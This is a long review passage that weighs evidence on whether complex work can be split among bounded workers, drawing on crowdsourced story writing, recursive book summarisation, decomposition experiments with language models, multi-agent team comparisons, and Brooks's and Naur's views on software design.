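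The program handled every passage, so part of the system covered the whole, but only to decide which passages belonged together. That is enough for an article about drains, which is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense because the advice on plungers barely affects the advice on baking soda. Choudhary points out that the system collects existing information, and doubts that this would be enough for original work such as designing software.

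The researchers tested the system on 11 questions. Paid reviewers rated its articles significantly higher than the comparison web pages, which included Google's top five results. The exception was travel, and Kittur thought this was probably because travel is such a big business online. That is plausible, but it also suggests that the crowd did well on other topics partly because the competing pages were weak.

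A fairer comparison would have been with one person given the same budget. Each article cost about $100. If all of that went on jobs paying a dollar each, it bought between 8 and 17 hours of work, which is a long time for a guide to unclogging a drain. Kittur said the cost might fall substantially if the results could appear as a list instead of a coherent article, so a good part of the money seems to have gone on making the pieces read as one text. The study is good evidence that a crowd can give a practical article a sensible structure without an editor, but much weaker evidence on whether dividing the work was worthwhile.

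### A story revised by strangers

Fiction is harder because its parts depend on one another. Kim and colleagues built Mechanical Novel, a system that turns a short description of an idea into a story in six scenes. For each scene in turn, five crowd workers each write a version and other workers vote for the best one. The draft tends to change direction abruptly.

Workers then revise the story in rounds. New workers read the whole story and write critiques, each ending with a suggestion that begins "What if". A vote picks one suggestion as the goal for the round, for example that a boy should learn something about the importance of family. Ten workers then vote on which scenes must change to meet the goal, and propose how to change them. The system opens a scene for editing if at least four of them choose it. Other workers vote on the proposed changes, rewrite the open scenes in order, and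 vote on the rewrites.

Kim and colleagues compared this with a crowd that also voted on which scenes to edit but had no common goal. Both crowds began with the same five drafts and revised them five times. Then 215 people who hadn't worked on the stories each read a pair of them side by side and chose between them.

| Which story ... | Common goal | No common goal |
|---|---|---|
| has the more complete plot? | 145 | 67 |
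| makes better use of writing style? | 143 | 72 |
| has better imagery? | 162 | 52 |
| is more coherent? | 115 | 98 |
| has fewer spelling and grammar mistakes? | 82 | 130 |
| do you like better overall? | 133 | 82 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for coherence. Agreeing on a goal helped the crowd with structure and, at least in the readers' opinion, with style. Length may explain some of this, because the stories with a common goal averaged 1,011 words and the others 624, and a longer story has more room for description and a proper ending. The same crowd did well on plot but badly on typing errors, and it chose fixing technical mistakes as its goal only once.

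One of the finished stories, about a girl called Kaley and her toy elephant, shows how incoherent they could be. Kaley's mother dies when Kaley is a baby, but three scenes later she gives Kaley peanuts to lure the missing elephant home. Kaley wakes to find the elephant in her bed, and in the next scene she is out on the road calling for it. The narration also switches suddenly to the first person: "I better go look for him right now!"

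A lack of information can't explain these mistakes, even though they look like the result of dividing the work. Anyone who worked on the story could have read all of it in about four minutes. But their jobs, which Kim and colleagues expected to take two to eight minutes, were to write a critique, cast a vote or improve a scene. Nobody had the job of checking that the facts agreed. Six scenes make 15 pairs, and asking someone whether the two scenes in each pair could both be true would have taken little work and would probably have caught the mistake about the peanuts.

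In a separate test, Kim and colleagues took a story by an experienced writer and planted one fault in each of six copies. When the fault was an abrupt ending (it had all been a dream), workers with a common goal gave 61% of their votes to the scenes that needed changing, against 30% in the other crowd. When the fault was spelling mistakes, the figures were 9% and 50%. Another fault was a set of unnecessary characters scattered through the story. Workers with a common goal gave 70% of their votes to the affected scenes, but none of their four edits solved the problem. Four edits are too few to prove much, but it makes sense that a fault spread over many scenes should be easier to notice than to remove one scene at a time.

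### Who may change the plan

The goals in Mechanical Novel had to be fairly specific. In an early version, the crowd wrote an outline before the story, and later workers followed it far too strictly, perhaps because they feared that a requester would reject work that departed from it and refuse to pay. Kim and colleagues then asked for a theme or a moral. Workers could choose a reasonable one but had trouble turning it into changes to the text. A "What if" question about the existing draft was concrete enough to act on and still left room for invention.

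Another solution is to let one person keep the plan. In *Ensemble*, Kim, Cheng and Bernstein describe a system in which a leader sets the direction of a story and the limits within which the crowd can contribute ideas. In their experience, too little structure makes a story sprawl, and too much stifles people. Over a hundred volunteers used the system in a month-long competition and started more than fifty stories. Ensemble is a sensible way to write with a crowd, but it doesn't refute the objection, because the leader holds the whole story in mind.

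*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), by Daniela Retelny and colleagues, makes the general case against fixing the steps in advance. According to 1cademy's notes on the paper, *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)*, workflows are of limited use when the situation is unpredictable and the goals change along the way, because people doing complex work then have to adapt in ways nobody planned for. The structure that a workflow enforces is still important in this account, so designers have to balance it against flexibility.

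Mechanical Novel partly answers this, because its steps are fixed but workers choose the goals. It also had no hidden leader, since the roughly eight accepted changes in an average story came from more than seven different people. But the crowd was cautious about what it changed. Workers suggested seven times that a story's whole concept be redone, and they were outvoted each time. Most often, they chose to add to the plot. A lone author who sees that the concept is wrong can throw it out, but it isn't clear that a crowd deciding by a series of majority votes ever would.

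### A clue in chapter 2

Suppose twenty people each write one chapter of a detective novel, and each sees only a brief. The victim dies in a boathouse at nine, when a neighbour with a good watch hears the shot. Four guests swear that Marcus was with them in the hall as the clock struck nine. In chapter 20 the detective proves that the clock was twenty minutes slow because Marcus had set it back in chapter 2.

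The writer of chapter 2 needs to know that the hall clock has stopped, that Marcus starts it again in front of the housekeeper, and that readers should see this and forget it. The brief can leave out that he is the murderer, although a writer who knows might hide the clue better. The writer of chapter 20 needs the facts as they appear in chapter 2, including who was in the hall, and an account of how the detective found out.

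People tend to forget the seventeen writers in between. If a character in chapter 6 looks at a phone and remarks that the hall clock is slow, the alibi collapses fourteen chapters early. Each of their briefs needs a line saying that nobody compares the hall clock with anything else. The brief for the chapter with the shot must also say that the neighbour's watch is right.

If the novel has thirty such threads and each takes 40 words in every brief, that adds only 1,200 words to a brief, or about five minutes' reading. So a planted clue is quite easy to divide once somebody has planned it, even though it seems to need a single mind. The planner, however, had to think through the whole story to foresee the phone in chapter 6.

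Suppose that after twelve chapters the author decides that the housekeeper did it. New briefs can deal with the known threads. Marcus's business with the clock becomes a false trail, chapter 20 needs an innocent explanation for it, and one of the remaining chapters needs evidence against the housekeeper.

But the new briefs leave out details that didn't matter under the old ending. The writer of chapter 5 sent the housekeeper to her sister's house that evening, just to get her out of a crowded scene. In chapter 9, her private thoughts show that she is astonished to hear of the death. Both details were harmless while Marcus was guilty, so neither is on anyone's list of threads.

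Bounded workers can still find both problems. The author can send each of the twelve finished chapters to a different reader and ask whether anything in it prevents the housekeeper from being the murderer. These twelve short jobs resemble the vote on which scenes to open in Mechanical Novel, except that those voters had the whole story in front of them. A change of plan therefore doesn't have to ruin coherence, as long as the whole text is reread after each change.

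The judgement that the new ending is better would be harder to divide. Readers have been growing fond of the housekeeper for twelve chapters. Whether her guilt is a good surprise or feels like a cheat depends on the combined effect of those chapters, and a reader who has seen only one of them can't tell which. The idea for the change probably also came from someone who had read them all and noticed that the housekeeper had become more interesting than Marcus.

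### Reading the same novel in pieces

A group that reads the novel in pieces has more trouble with the clock than the group that writes it, because nobody reading chapter 2 knows that the clock will matter.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried this with a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Christiano was one of the researchers, who wanted to apply the ideas behind amplification to a realistic task. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, while the books in its training set averaged more than 100,000 words. The software cut each book into short passages, which the model summarised. The software then joined the summaries of about ten to thirteen passages for the model to summarise, and repeated this process until there was a single summary of the book. Each call to the model also included as many of the preceding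 summaries as would fit.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, the model's summaries scored significantly lower than the human ones.

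The summaries contained much of the important information but often read like a list of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, by a version of the model trained only to imitate human examples, mentions a woman called Laura who has aggressive breast cancer, then moves to Middle East policy in the next sentence. The detail had reached the final summary without the reason for including it. Whole-book summaries were also rated significantly lower than those from any of the separate steps, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary. Even changing the randomly chosen points where the software cut the text made a noticeable difference.

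Wu and colleagues thought that dividing the task might be a fundamental limitation, and gave mystery novels as an example. The model that summarises chapter 2 has to make the text five to ten times shorter, so it will very likely leave out a sentence about a clock, which is the right choice given the text it has. When the solution in chapter 20 refers to the clock, the model at the next level has no earlier mention of it.

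Christiano's reply about recomputing a branch offers a remedy here, since someone who has reached chapter 20 can ask what the earlier chapters established about the clock. Wu and colleagues' procedure was fixed and only went upwards, so it had no way to send a question back down. They suggested that a model might learn a better way to divide the work. They were less hopeful about capturing a love affair or a resentment that builds up through details too small to appear in any chapter's summary. Someone could go back and ask about the resentment after a final quarrel, but nothing would prompt the question if the book had no quarrel.

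People do better when they know from the start that they are looking for a culprit. *CrowdIA* is a system that gives crowd workers a mystery in "context slices", with the output of each step feeding the next. The crowds solved two mysteries and came within one step of solving a third, and their intermediate results showed their reasoning and evidence. Three mysteries are a small sample, but they show that readers can still find clues in a divided text when they all know what counts as a clue, which readers of an ordinary novel don't.

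### What a supervisor gains and loses

Wu and colleagues divided the task mainly so that people could supervise it. Reading a whole novel before judging one summary is very slow, and they estimated that collecting data this way would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Dividing the task into a tree let a person judge a single step without having read the book. Someone who doubted a statement in the final summary could often trace it back through the levels of the tree to a passage in the original.

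An error in a model's summary of *Pride and Prejudice* shows the weakness of judging steps separately. A man asks the heroine for her hand, and the chapter makes it clear that he means for a dance. The model had only a short passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues told the people judging each step to compare the summary only with the text the model had received, so a careful judge could have approved this one. Similarly, with Ought's film reviews, false claims passed after judges accepted every part of the argument.

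If the final summary falsely reports a marriage proposal, the error is easy to trace because someone can look the claim up. Leaving out the clock is worse, because nothing in the summary would make a reader suspect the omission.

### Trees against running summaries

Developers had meanwhile begun to link many calls to a language model, much as designers had linked crowd workers. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) analyses 107 papers to find which arrangements suit which aims. For creative results, for instance, a designer can have several workers or models do the same job independently, or let them communicate.

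*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of summarising books, using 100 recently published ones averaging 190,000 tokens. One was a tree like the one Wu and colleagues had used. In the other, the model read the book in order and kept a running summary, updating it after every chunk and shortening it whenever it got too long. The running summary seemed to have an advantage, because a model that summarises a late chunk on its own may not know who the people in it are.

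Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries by GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, and marked whatever confused them. They marked 353 problems in the summaries from the tree and 840 in the running summaries. Other proofreaders in the group checked the marks and agreed with about 80% of them.

Chang and colleagues sorted the problems into eight types. The most common were omissions, such as a summary that includes a mysterious man but not who he is, or one in which a character is captured on a mission to find someone, with no mention of what happened to that person. The tree did better on every type except inconsistency, where both arrangements produced about one error per hundred sentences. In one example of inconsistency, a character marries his brother to a woman who is apparently their mother.

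That rate is low, but summaries are short. At the same rate, a novel of 8,000 sentences would contain about 80 contradictions. The proofreaders also hadn't read the books, so they could spot contradictions within a summary but couldn't tell whether it was accurate.

The running summary probably did worse because updating is harder than merging. At every chunk the model must decide what to add, what to drop, and whether to rearrange what it already has. Results for Claude 2, an Anthropic model that could take in much more text, support this. Chang and colleagues scored summaries by the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 found none of the eight problems. When Claude 2 read in chunks of 2,048 tokens, the tree scored 91.1 and the running summary 78.6. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, the tree scored 90.3 and the running summary 90.9. An average book makes about 93 small chunks but only three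 large ones, so with large chunks the model had far fewer chances to make its summary worse.

The tree's summaries were therefore almost as coherent with small pieces as with large ones, while the chain needed large pieces. This is consistent with the trouble Relay's players had when each inherited a document from everyone before them. But when the proofreaders compared GPT-4's summaries in pairs, they preferred the chain's running summaries for their level of detail in 83% of cases and the tree's in 11%. They preferred the tree's for structure, by 59% to 35%, but only narrowly overall, by 54% to 44%.

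The summaries' voice suffered, which the score didn't measure. GPT-4 tended to fill its summaries with vague sentences about the characters' resilience and the complexities of life. Claude 2 rarely wrote like this when it read in large chunks.

These models are old, and a current one could read most of the 100 books whole. The tasks also only required the models to summarize existing books, not write new ones. Having a model write a long text both in one go and in parts would test the objection more directly, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues did this.

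In 2023, a larger context window didn't guarantee a better grasp of a book. Claude 2 read one of the novels, about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, in chunks of 88,000 tokens. Its summary left out the first generation's entire story and concentrated on the end of the book. The proportion of clear sentences in a summary can't reveal this omission, because only someone who knows the book would notice it.

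## Experiments with language models given short contexts

The book-summary studies compared ways of dividing a text. Several later experiments compare one model that has a whole task in its context with models that each have a piece of it, usually on tasks where a program can check the answer. Sharing the work among several agents raised the score by 81% on one kind of task and lowered it by as much as 70% on another. The effect depends a lot on how the parts of the task are connected and on who worked out how to divide it.

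### GPT-3 and nested brackets

In an early test, the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets, such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, after showing it ten solved examples. GPT-3 got 15% of the simplest problems right when the examples contained only answers, and 66% when they showed each operation in turn, from the innermost brackets outwards. Showing these steps raised accuracy from 4% to 39% on problems with one more level of nesting, and from under 2% to 17% on problems with two more. Padding the prompt with spaces, to give the model as much computation but no steps, didn't help.

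GPT-3 had the whole problem in its context during all of those steps. A second test used separate calls to evaluate functions defined in terms of one another, such as g(x) = 2f(x + 1) + 5f(x − 3). One call listed the values needed, others computed them, and another combined the results. This method got 22% of the easiest problems right, compared with 2.8% for direct answers. It got only 0.9% right on problems two levels deeper.

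In both tests, EleutherAI wrote the examples that showed GPT-3 how to divide the work. EleutherAI also gave GPT-3 word problems with five possible answers each. GPT-3 scored 21% to 22%, about the same as guessing, with or without worked solutions. EleutherAI suspected that getting from the story to the right calculation took conceptual leaps that the solutions left out. Current models do this arithmetic easily, but later experiments have the same weakness. Bounded workers do much better when the way to divide the problem is already known.

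### Reasoning with most of the past deleted

A reasoning model normally keeps all its working in context. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, tested how much of that working the model needs. The model thinks until it has filled a window of 8,000 tokens. The software then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of the working (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000, and the model continues from there. Five windows allow 24,000 tokens of thinking.

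They trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters this way on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and trained a second copy to reason for 24,000 tokens without deleting anything. The model that deleted text scored higher on three mathematics competitions, and matched or slightly beat the second copy on graduate-level science questions and programming. A third copy, limited to 8,000 tokens of reasoning in total, did 5.5% worse than the model that deleted text, so the later windows were useful.

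The software cut the reasoning whenever the window filled up, not at planned points, and the model learned through training to leave what it needed near the end of each window. Those notes take up half of the next window, but they never get longer, so the chain doesn't stall as Relay's did. The notes do have to be long enough. With windows of 2,000 tokens, of which 1,000 were carried over, the model did worse throughout, though training still improved it.

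Much larger models can work like this without special training. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 161 of the science questions with windows of 16,000 tokens, compared with 159 with its full working in view. On crosswords, models without their full working in view did about as well as usual on seven-by-seven grids but worse on fourteen-by-fourteen grids. Every answer in a crossword constrains the answers that cross it, and on a large grid the words found so far may not fit in what the model carries over. Aghajohari and colleagues also say that the method could never work for tasks that depend on information spread throughout a long text.

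Some research resembles the competition problems, such as a long derivation after someone has settled on the approach. The question takes a few lines and remains visible throughout, and the useful results so far fit into 4,000 tokens, which the researchers estimate is about ten textbook pages. That is far more than the 400 characters workers got in Ought's experiments. But a month of failed experiments is different, because nobody knows at the time which details of a failure will matter later.

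### A million moves, and who planned them

MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, imposes a much tighter limit. It solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Single models that try to write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six discs, but almost never with more.

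For each move, MAKER makes separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call gets the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer leads by three votes. It throws out answers that are badly formatted or unusually long, since those are more often wrong. MAKER made every move correctly.

The voting explains how this is possible. Suppose that each call is right with probability $p$, and that all the wrong calls give the same answer, which is the worst case. If an answer wins when it leads by $k$ votes, the right one wins with probability

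$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

A model that makes one error in a thousand moves has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. This assumes that calls to the model err independently, which is only roughly true. One move took 18 votes because several calls read a list of discs from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disc for the top one.

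MAKER's designers provided nearly all of the plan. Every prompt told the model to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A worker can follow this rule perfectly without knowing why it solves the puzzle. The designers also decided what counts as a step and how to write down a position. However, models most often suggest this same strategy when they aren't given one, and the paper acknowledges that it tests the execution of a plan, not insight.

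MAKER is therefore Turing's relay with a vote at every step. It is very good evidence that small errors need not ruin a long chain of bounded workers, which matters for any research that includes long routine calculations. But it is almost no evidence that the workers could have found the rule. *LEAD* (2026) uses a similar arrangement as a baseline, in which each model call sees only the current position in the Towers of Hanoi or in a puzzle about swapping two blocks of checkers.

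In a smaller experiment in the MAKER paper, GPT-4.1 mini also had to split up the problem itself. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the answers, and other calls voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of products of two six-digit numbers. However, the model's training data presumably contained many explanations of long multiplication.

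### Cutting up a long text

For tasks that involve a long text, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three ways in which dividing the text can go wrong. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of the ideal score that the divided system keeps. They write it as

$$\rho=\rho_{\text{task}}\times\rho_{\text{agg}}\times\rho_{\text{model}}.$$

The first factor, $\rho_{\text{task}}$, is the fraction of the ideal score that remains if every worker sends perfect notes on its piece and the best possible manager combines them. It is low when the answer depends on connections that no such notes can convey. The second, $\rho_{\text{agg}}$, measures the loss when the real manager combines perfect notes badly, and $\rho_{\text{model}}$ measures the loss from the workers' mistakes. If each factor is 0.9, the system keeps about 73% of the ideal score. A single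 model avoids the first two losses, but it makes more mistakes as its input gets longer.

The experiments used texts of 128,000 tokens. A language model acting as the planner wrote the briefs. For example, when the task was to find the second smallest number in a long list, the planner had each worker report the two smallest numbers in its piece, since the two smallest in the whole list might be in the same piece. The table gives the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

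| Task | Whole text at once | Pieces of 1,000 tokens | Best size of piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Find, say, the second smallest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Summarise a book | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Name a hidden character in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

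The last column slightly overstates how well the divided system performs, because it uses the piece size that turned out best. However, Xu and colleagues found that a trial on five documents usually picked a size nearly as good. Medium-sized pieces helped on every task except the last. Very small ones helped only with the lists, where a worker doesn't need to know anything about the other pieces.

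The results also depended on the model. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, looked up values in the full text without error, so dividing that task could not have improved its score. But it found the right number in the long list only 33% of the time, while Llama found it 57% of the time when the list was split into pieces.

The lists have little in common with the disputed parts of research, but they resemble some of the surrounding work, such as searching a thousand papers for measurements of one quantity. The questions and summaries are somewhat closer to the disputed parts because they require connecting some distant passages, and dividing the text still helped with them.

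To name the hidden character, a model has to work out from the conversations who is missing. Llama's score fell from 0.18 with the whole script to 0.04 with pieces of 1,000 tokens, and recovered only when the pieces were so large that two of them covered the whole script. If the objection is right, we should expect this result in a task whose evidence is spread over many relationships. But even with the whole script, the model named the wrong character more than four times out of five.

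### When every pair counts

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to divide a text. The software stores the text outside the model's context, and the main model at first gets little more than the text's length and opening words. The main model then writes programs that read parts of the text and send pieces to other models, any number of times. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a model that works on each sub-problem in a separate context and returns only the answer, much like a worker in HCH.

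In the main experiments, GPT-5 managed the task and the smaller GPT-5 mini handled the pieces. One task required a model to sort nearly all the questions in a 131,000-token list by meaning and count the results. GPT-5 scored 44 out of 100 with the whole list in its context and 56 with the recursive method. Another task used only 32,000 tokens but asked for all the pairs of entries that met some condition. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong pairs. The recursive method scored 58, or 76 when the calls could go three levels deep.

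The text fitted easily into GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, but GPT-5 may have failed partly because it couldn't write out the whole answer, which can be an extremely long list. Zhang and colleagues say that a model has to assemble this list from the outputs of many calls. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that short contexts work well on a densely connected task.

Finding the pairs also requires less comparison between entries than it seems to. Suppose the query is for every pair in which one entry is about a place and the other is about a number. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 entries, but a worker can label each entry without seeing the others, and a short program can then match the labels. GPT-5 scored 44 using only the programming environment, without passing any pieces to other models.

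Checking every pair therefore takes little work if someone knows in advance what makes a pair matter. In the Go example, the weak group of stones had no such label until a worker studying one branch discovered the weakness. Research has both kinds of problem. Finding pairs of drugs that act on the same protein is like the test, whereas noticing that an odd result in one experiment undermines the assumptions of another is like the Go example. None of these experiments with language models includes a good example of the second kind of problem in which the model with everything in context does well.

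### Having the text and using it

Experimenters usually test a model that has the whole text in its context as a substitute for someone who understands the whole problem. But a model can have every sentence available and still fail to connect two of them, as Claude 2 did when it read long stretches of the family novel and left out the first generation.

How well a model uses a long text depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues note that leading models can reliably find a single planted fact in more than a million tokens, yet struggle with far shorter texts when the answer depends on almost every line. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that length alone can harm reasoning, even when the model finds the right passage. It also cites findings that failures often depend more on how hard the reasoning is than on how long the text is.

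Language models still had trouble with long texts as of October 2026. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, along with two recent general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. On one set of questions, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% with texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% with texts of around 20,000. The longer texts may have had harder questions, which would explain part of the fall. But the other two models also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens, and in another test all three did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the text.

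When a divided system beats a single model, the reason may simply be that its workers didn't have to read a long text that they would have used badly. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the divided system understands the whole. On the script task, for example, neither the divided system nor the single model seems to have understood the whole script.

A scientist who has spent ten years on a problem also differs from a model with ten years of laboratory notes in its context, because the work has changed the scientist's brain, while reading the notes leaves the model's weights unchanged. If holistic understanding comes from long practice, as Wei Dai's argument about trained skill suggests, then neither kind of worker compared in these experiments has it. The experiments are fair tests of how to organise current models, but they test the objection only indirectly.

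### Teams with the same budget

A team of agents often does more computation than the single agent it is compared with, so a better score may come from the extra computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving a team and a single agent the same maximum number of iterations in total, so each team member had fewer. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, which differed in whether an agent was in charge and whether the members could talk to one another.

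The table shows the average success rate of single agents and how much higher or lower the best and worst kinds of team scored.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
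| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The change averaged −0.3% across all tasks and teams, but the results varied widely. In the financial tasks, one agent could read official filings while another looked at news and a third considered the effects on a company's operations. A lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent tended to look at too few sources.

Making an object in Minecraft might take three actions: looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. A team would have one agent look up the recipe, another check materials that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. The team used up its budget discussing a task that could hardly be divided.

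The Towers of Hanoi is also strictly sequential, yet about a million short-lived workers completed it by taking turns. Each received the complete position and took the next step. A sequential task with a small state therefore suits workers who take turns, but it can go badly when several agents work on it together.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds for newer models, tasks will stop being worth sharing as single agents get better at them. However, their formula explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores, and the software and command-line results come from 20 tasks for each combination of model and team.

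Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to favour the single agent. Let $C$ be the full context, $M$ the messages that team members write about it, and $Y$ the right answer. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, says that

$$I(Y;M)\leq I(Y;C),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages computed from a text can't reveal more about the answer than the text does. A model that used its context perfectly would therefore gain nothing by reading its colleagues' notes instead. Tran and Kiela predicted that teams would catch up if the single agent used its context badly or if the team spent more on computation. They then tested three families of models on questions that require several linked facts. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, single agents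 did as well as teams or better.

*PACE* (2026), a review of such comparisons, found similar results. In 18 comparisons on software and command-line tasks with matched iterations, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Each comparison used only 20 tasks, so the average loss is less than one task. The one exception was two methods in which several models debate a question or pool their answers. These scored 1.3 and 2.7 points higher than asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. But the models in a debate normally all see the whole question, so the exception has little to do with bounded workers.

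Aghajohari and colleagues gave two models the same number of thinking tokens, and the one that discarded earlier tokens as it went did at least as well as the one that kept its full context. It also needs much less compute when the reasoning is long. They estimate that training a model to think for about 95,000 tokens on average would take 7 months on one Nvidia H100 chip if it discards earlier tokens and 27 months if it keeps them, because in a full context every new token adds to what the model has to process for all later ones.

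For people who want to run a divided system directly, these comparisons support the efficiency reading on many everyday tasks. The standard for amplification is lower, and Zhang and colleagues' recursive method would meet it on the counting task, where it scored 12 points higher than GPT-5 alone at about three times the price.

### The source of the division

In MAKER's main run, people divided the task. Xu and colleagues used a planner to divide their tasks, but the planner could check its briefs against a few examples with known answers and revise them. The financial tasks divided into parts that analysts would recognise at once.

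Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this help directly on hard reasoning problems whose sub-problems depend on one another. GPT-5.2 attempted the problems alone, then with the recursive method, and then with the recursive method plus hints about how to divide such problems. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved in each case.

| Subject | Alone | Recursive method | Recursive method with hints |
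|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All subjects | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The recursive method gained 12 points overall, and the hints added another 15. In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it had to divide the problems without help than when it didn't divide them at all. With hints, it did better than it had alone. These problems could evidently be divided, but GPT-5.2 was bad at finding out how. (The gains in chess and logic may owe as much to the programming environment, which the model didn't have when it worked alone.)

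Models may learn to divide problems better. On the counting task, Zhang and colleagues found that a single worked example improved both the model's first attempt to divide the problem and its final score, even when the example was about something else. They also trained a small model on 1,000 records of a larger one using the recursive method, and the small model's scores on unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28%. So dividing problems seems to be partly a general skill, which is encouraging for factored cognition.

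But the reasoning problems were built out of sub-problems, so the hints had a structure to point to. A laboratory with twelve proposals can't be sure that its problem has such a structure. Nor can it check a plan against known answers before deciding which proposal to fund, as Xu and colleagues' planner could.

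## Engineering projects: one designer or many

Engineers have long had to design things too big for one person, and they disagree about how much of the design itself can be divided. Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's 1960s mainframes. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that the most important quality of a design is conceptual integrity, meaning that the whole system follows one set of ideas. He preferred to leave out a good feature if it didn't fit those ideas, and he believed that such a design has to come from one mind or from a very few people who agree.

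Brooks had tried using many designers on OS/360. One manager had ten good designers and asked for ten months to write the specification, three more than the schedule allowed. Another had 150 programmers and promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the larger team. They were three months late anyway, and he estimated that the lack of a coherent design added a year to the debugging.

Part of the trouble with large groups is that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Among $n$ people there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 people have 45 pairs and 100 people have 4,950. If every pair needed half an hour a week to keep its work consistent, each person would spend four and a half hours a week talking in a group of 10, and nearly 50 in a group of 100. A hierarchy can connect 100 people with 99 links, but those links are enough only if people who aren't linked have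 little to tell each other.

Brooks accepted that many people can build a system once a few architects have decided what it should do. On his view, bounded workers could do most of the labour but could not make those decisions, which are the part of the work that the objection is about.

### Knowledge that the documents didn't carry

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, went further in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), arguing that programmers mainly produce a theory in their own heads and that the program text is secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the activity it supports, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change the program when needs change. Knowing how best to change it is very close to understanding the whole.

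His main example was a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run. A second group took it over to extend it to a slightly larger language. They had the annotated program, full documentation and advice from the original group, but in several important cases they still proposed patches that would have ruined the design. They had overlooked features, discussed at length in the documentation, that already made the changes easy. The original group saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions. About ten years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the original group's help, its original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

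The second group's brief already contained what they missed, so a longer one wouldn't have helped. Naur thought that programmers can't rely on any set of rules to recognize when a new requirement resembles something the design already handles. He concluded that nobody can recover a program's theory from documents alone, and that newcomers have to learn it by working alongside people who have it.

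That is a very strong conclusion to draw from a couple of projects. Programmers do sometimes take over abandoned software and improve it. Naur could reply that these programmers build a new theory, which takes time and may not match the old one. A bounded worker could do the same only if it could build a good enough theory in one sitting.

Steven Byrnes has described similar problems in teams that design hardware. In his last job he often sketched algorithms, read specification sheets for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed, although he wasn't the best person at any of these. He did it because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappeared once somebody realised that the team had slightly misunderstood the users' requirements.

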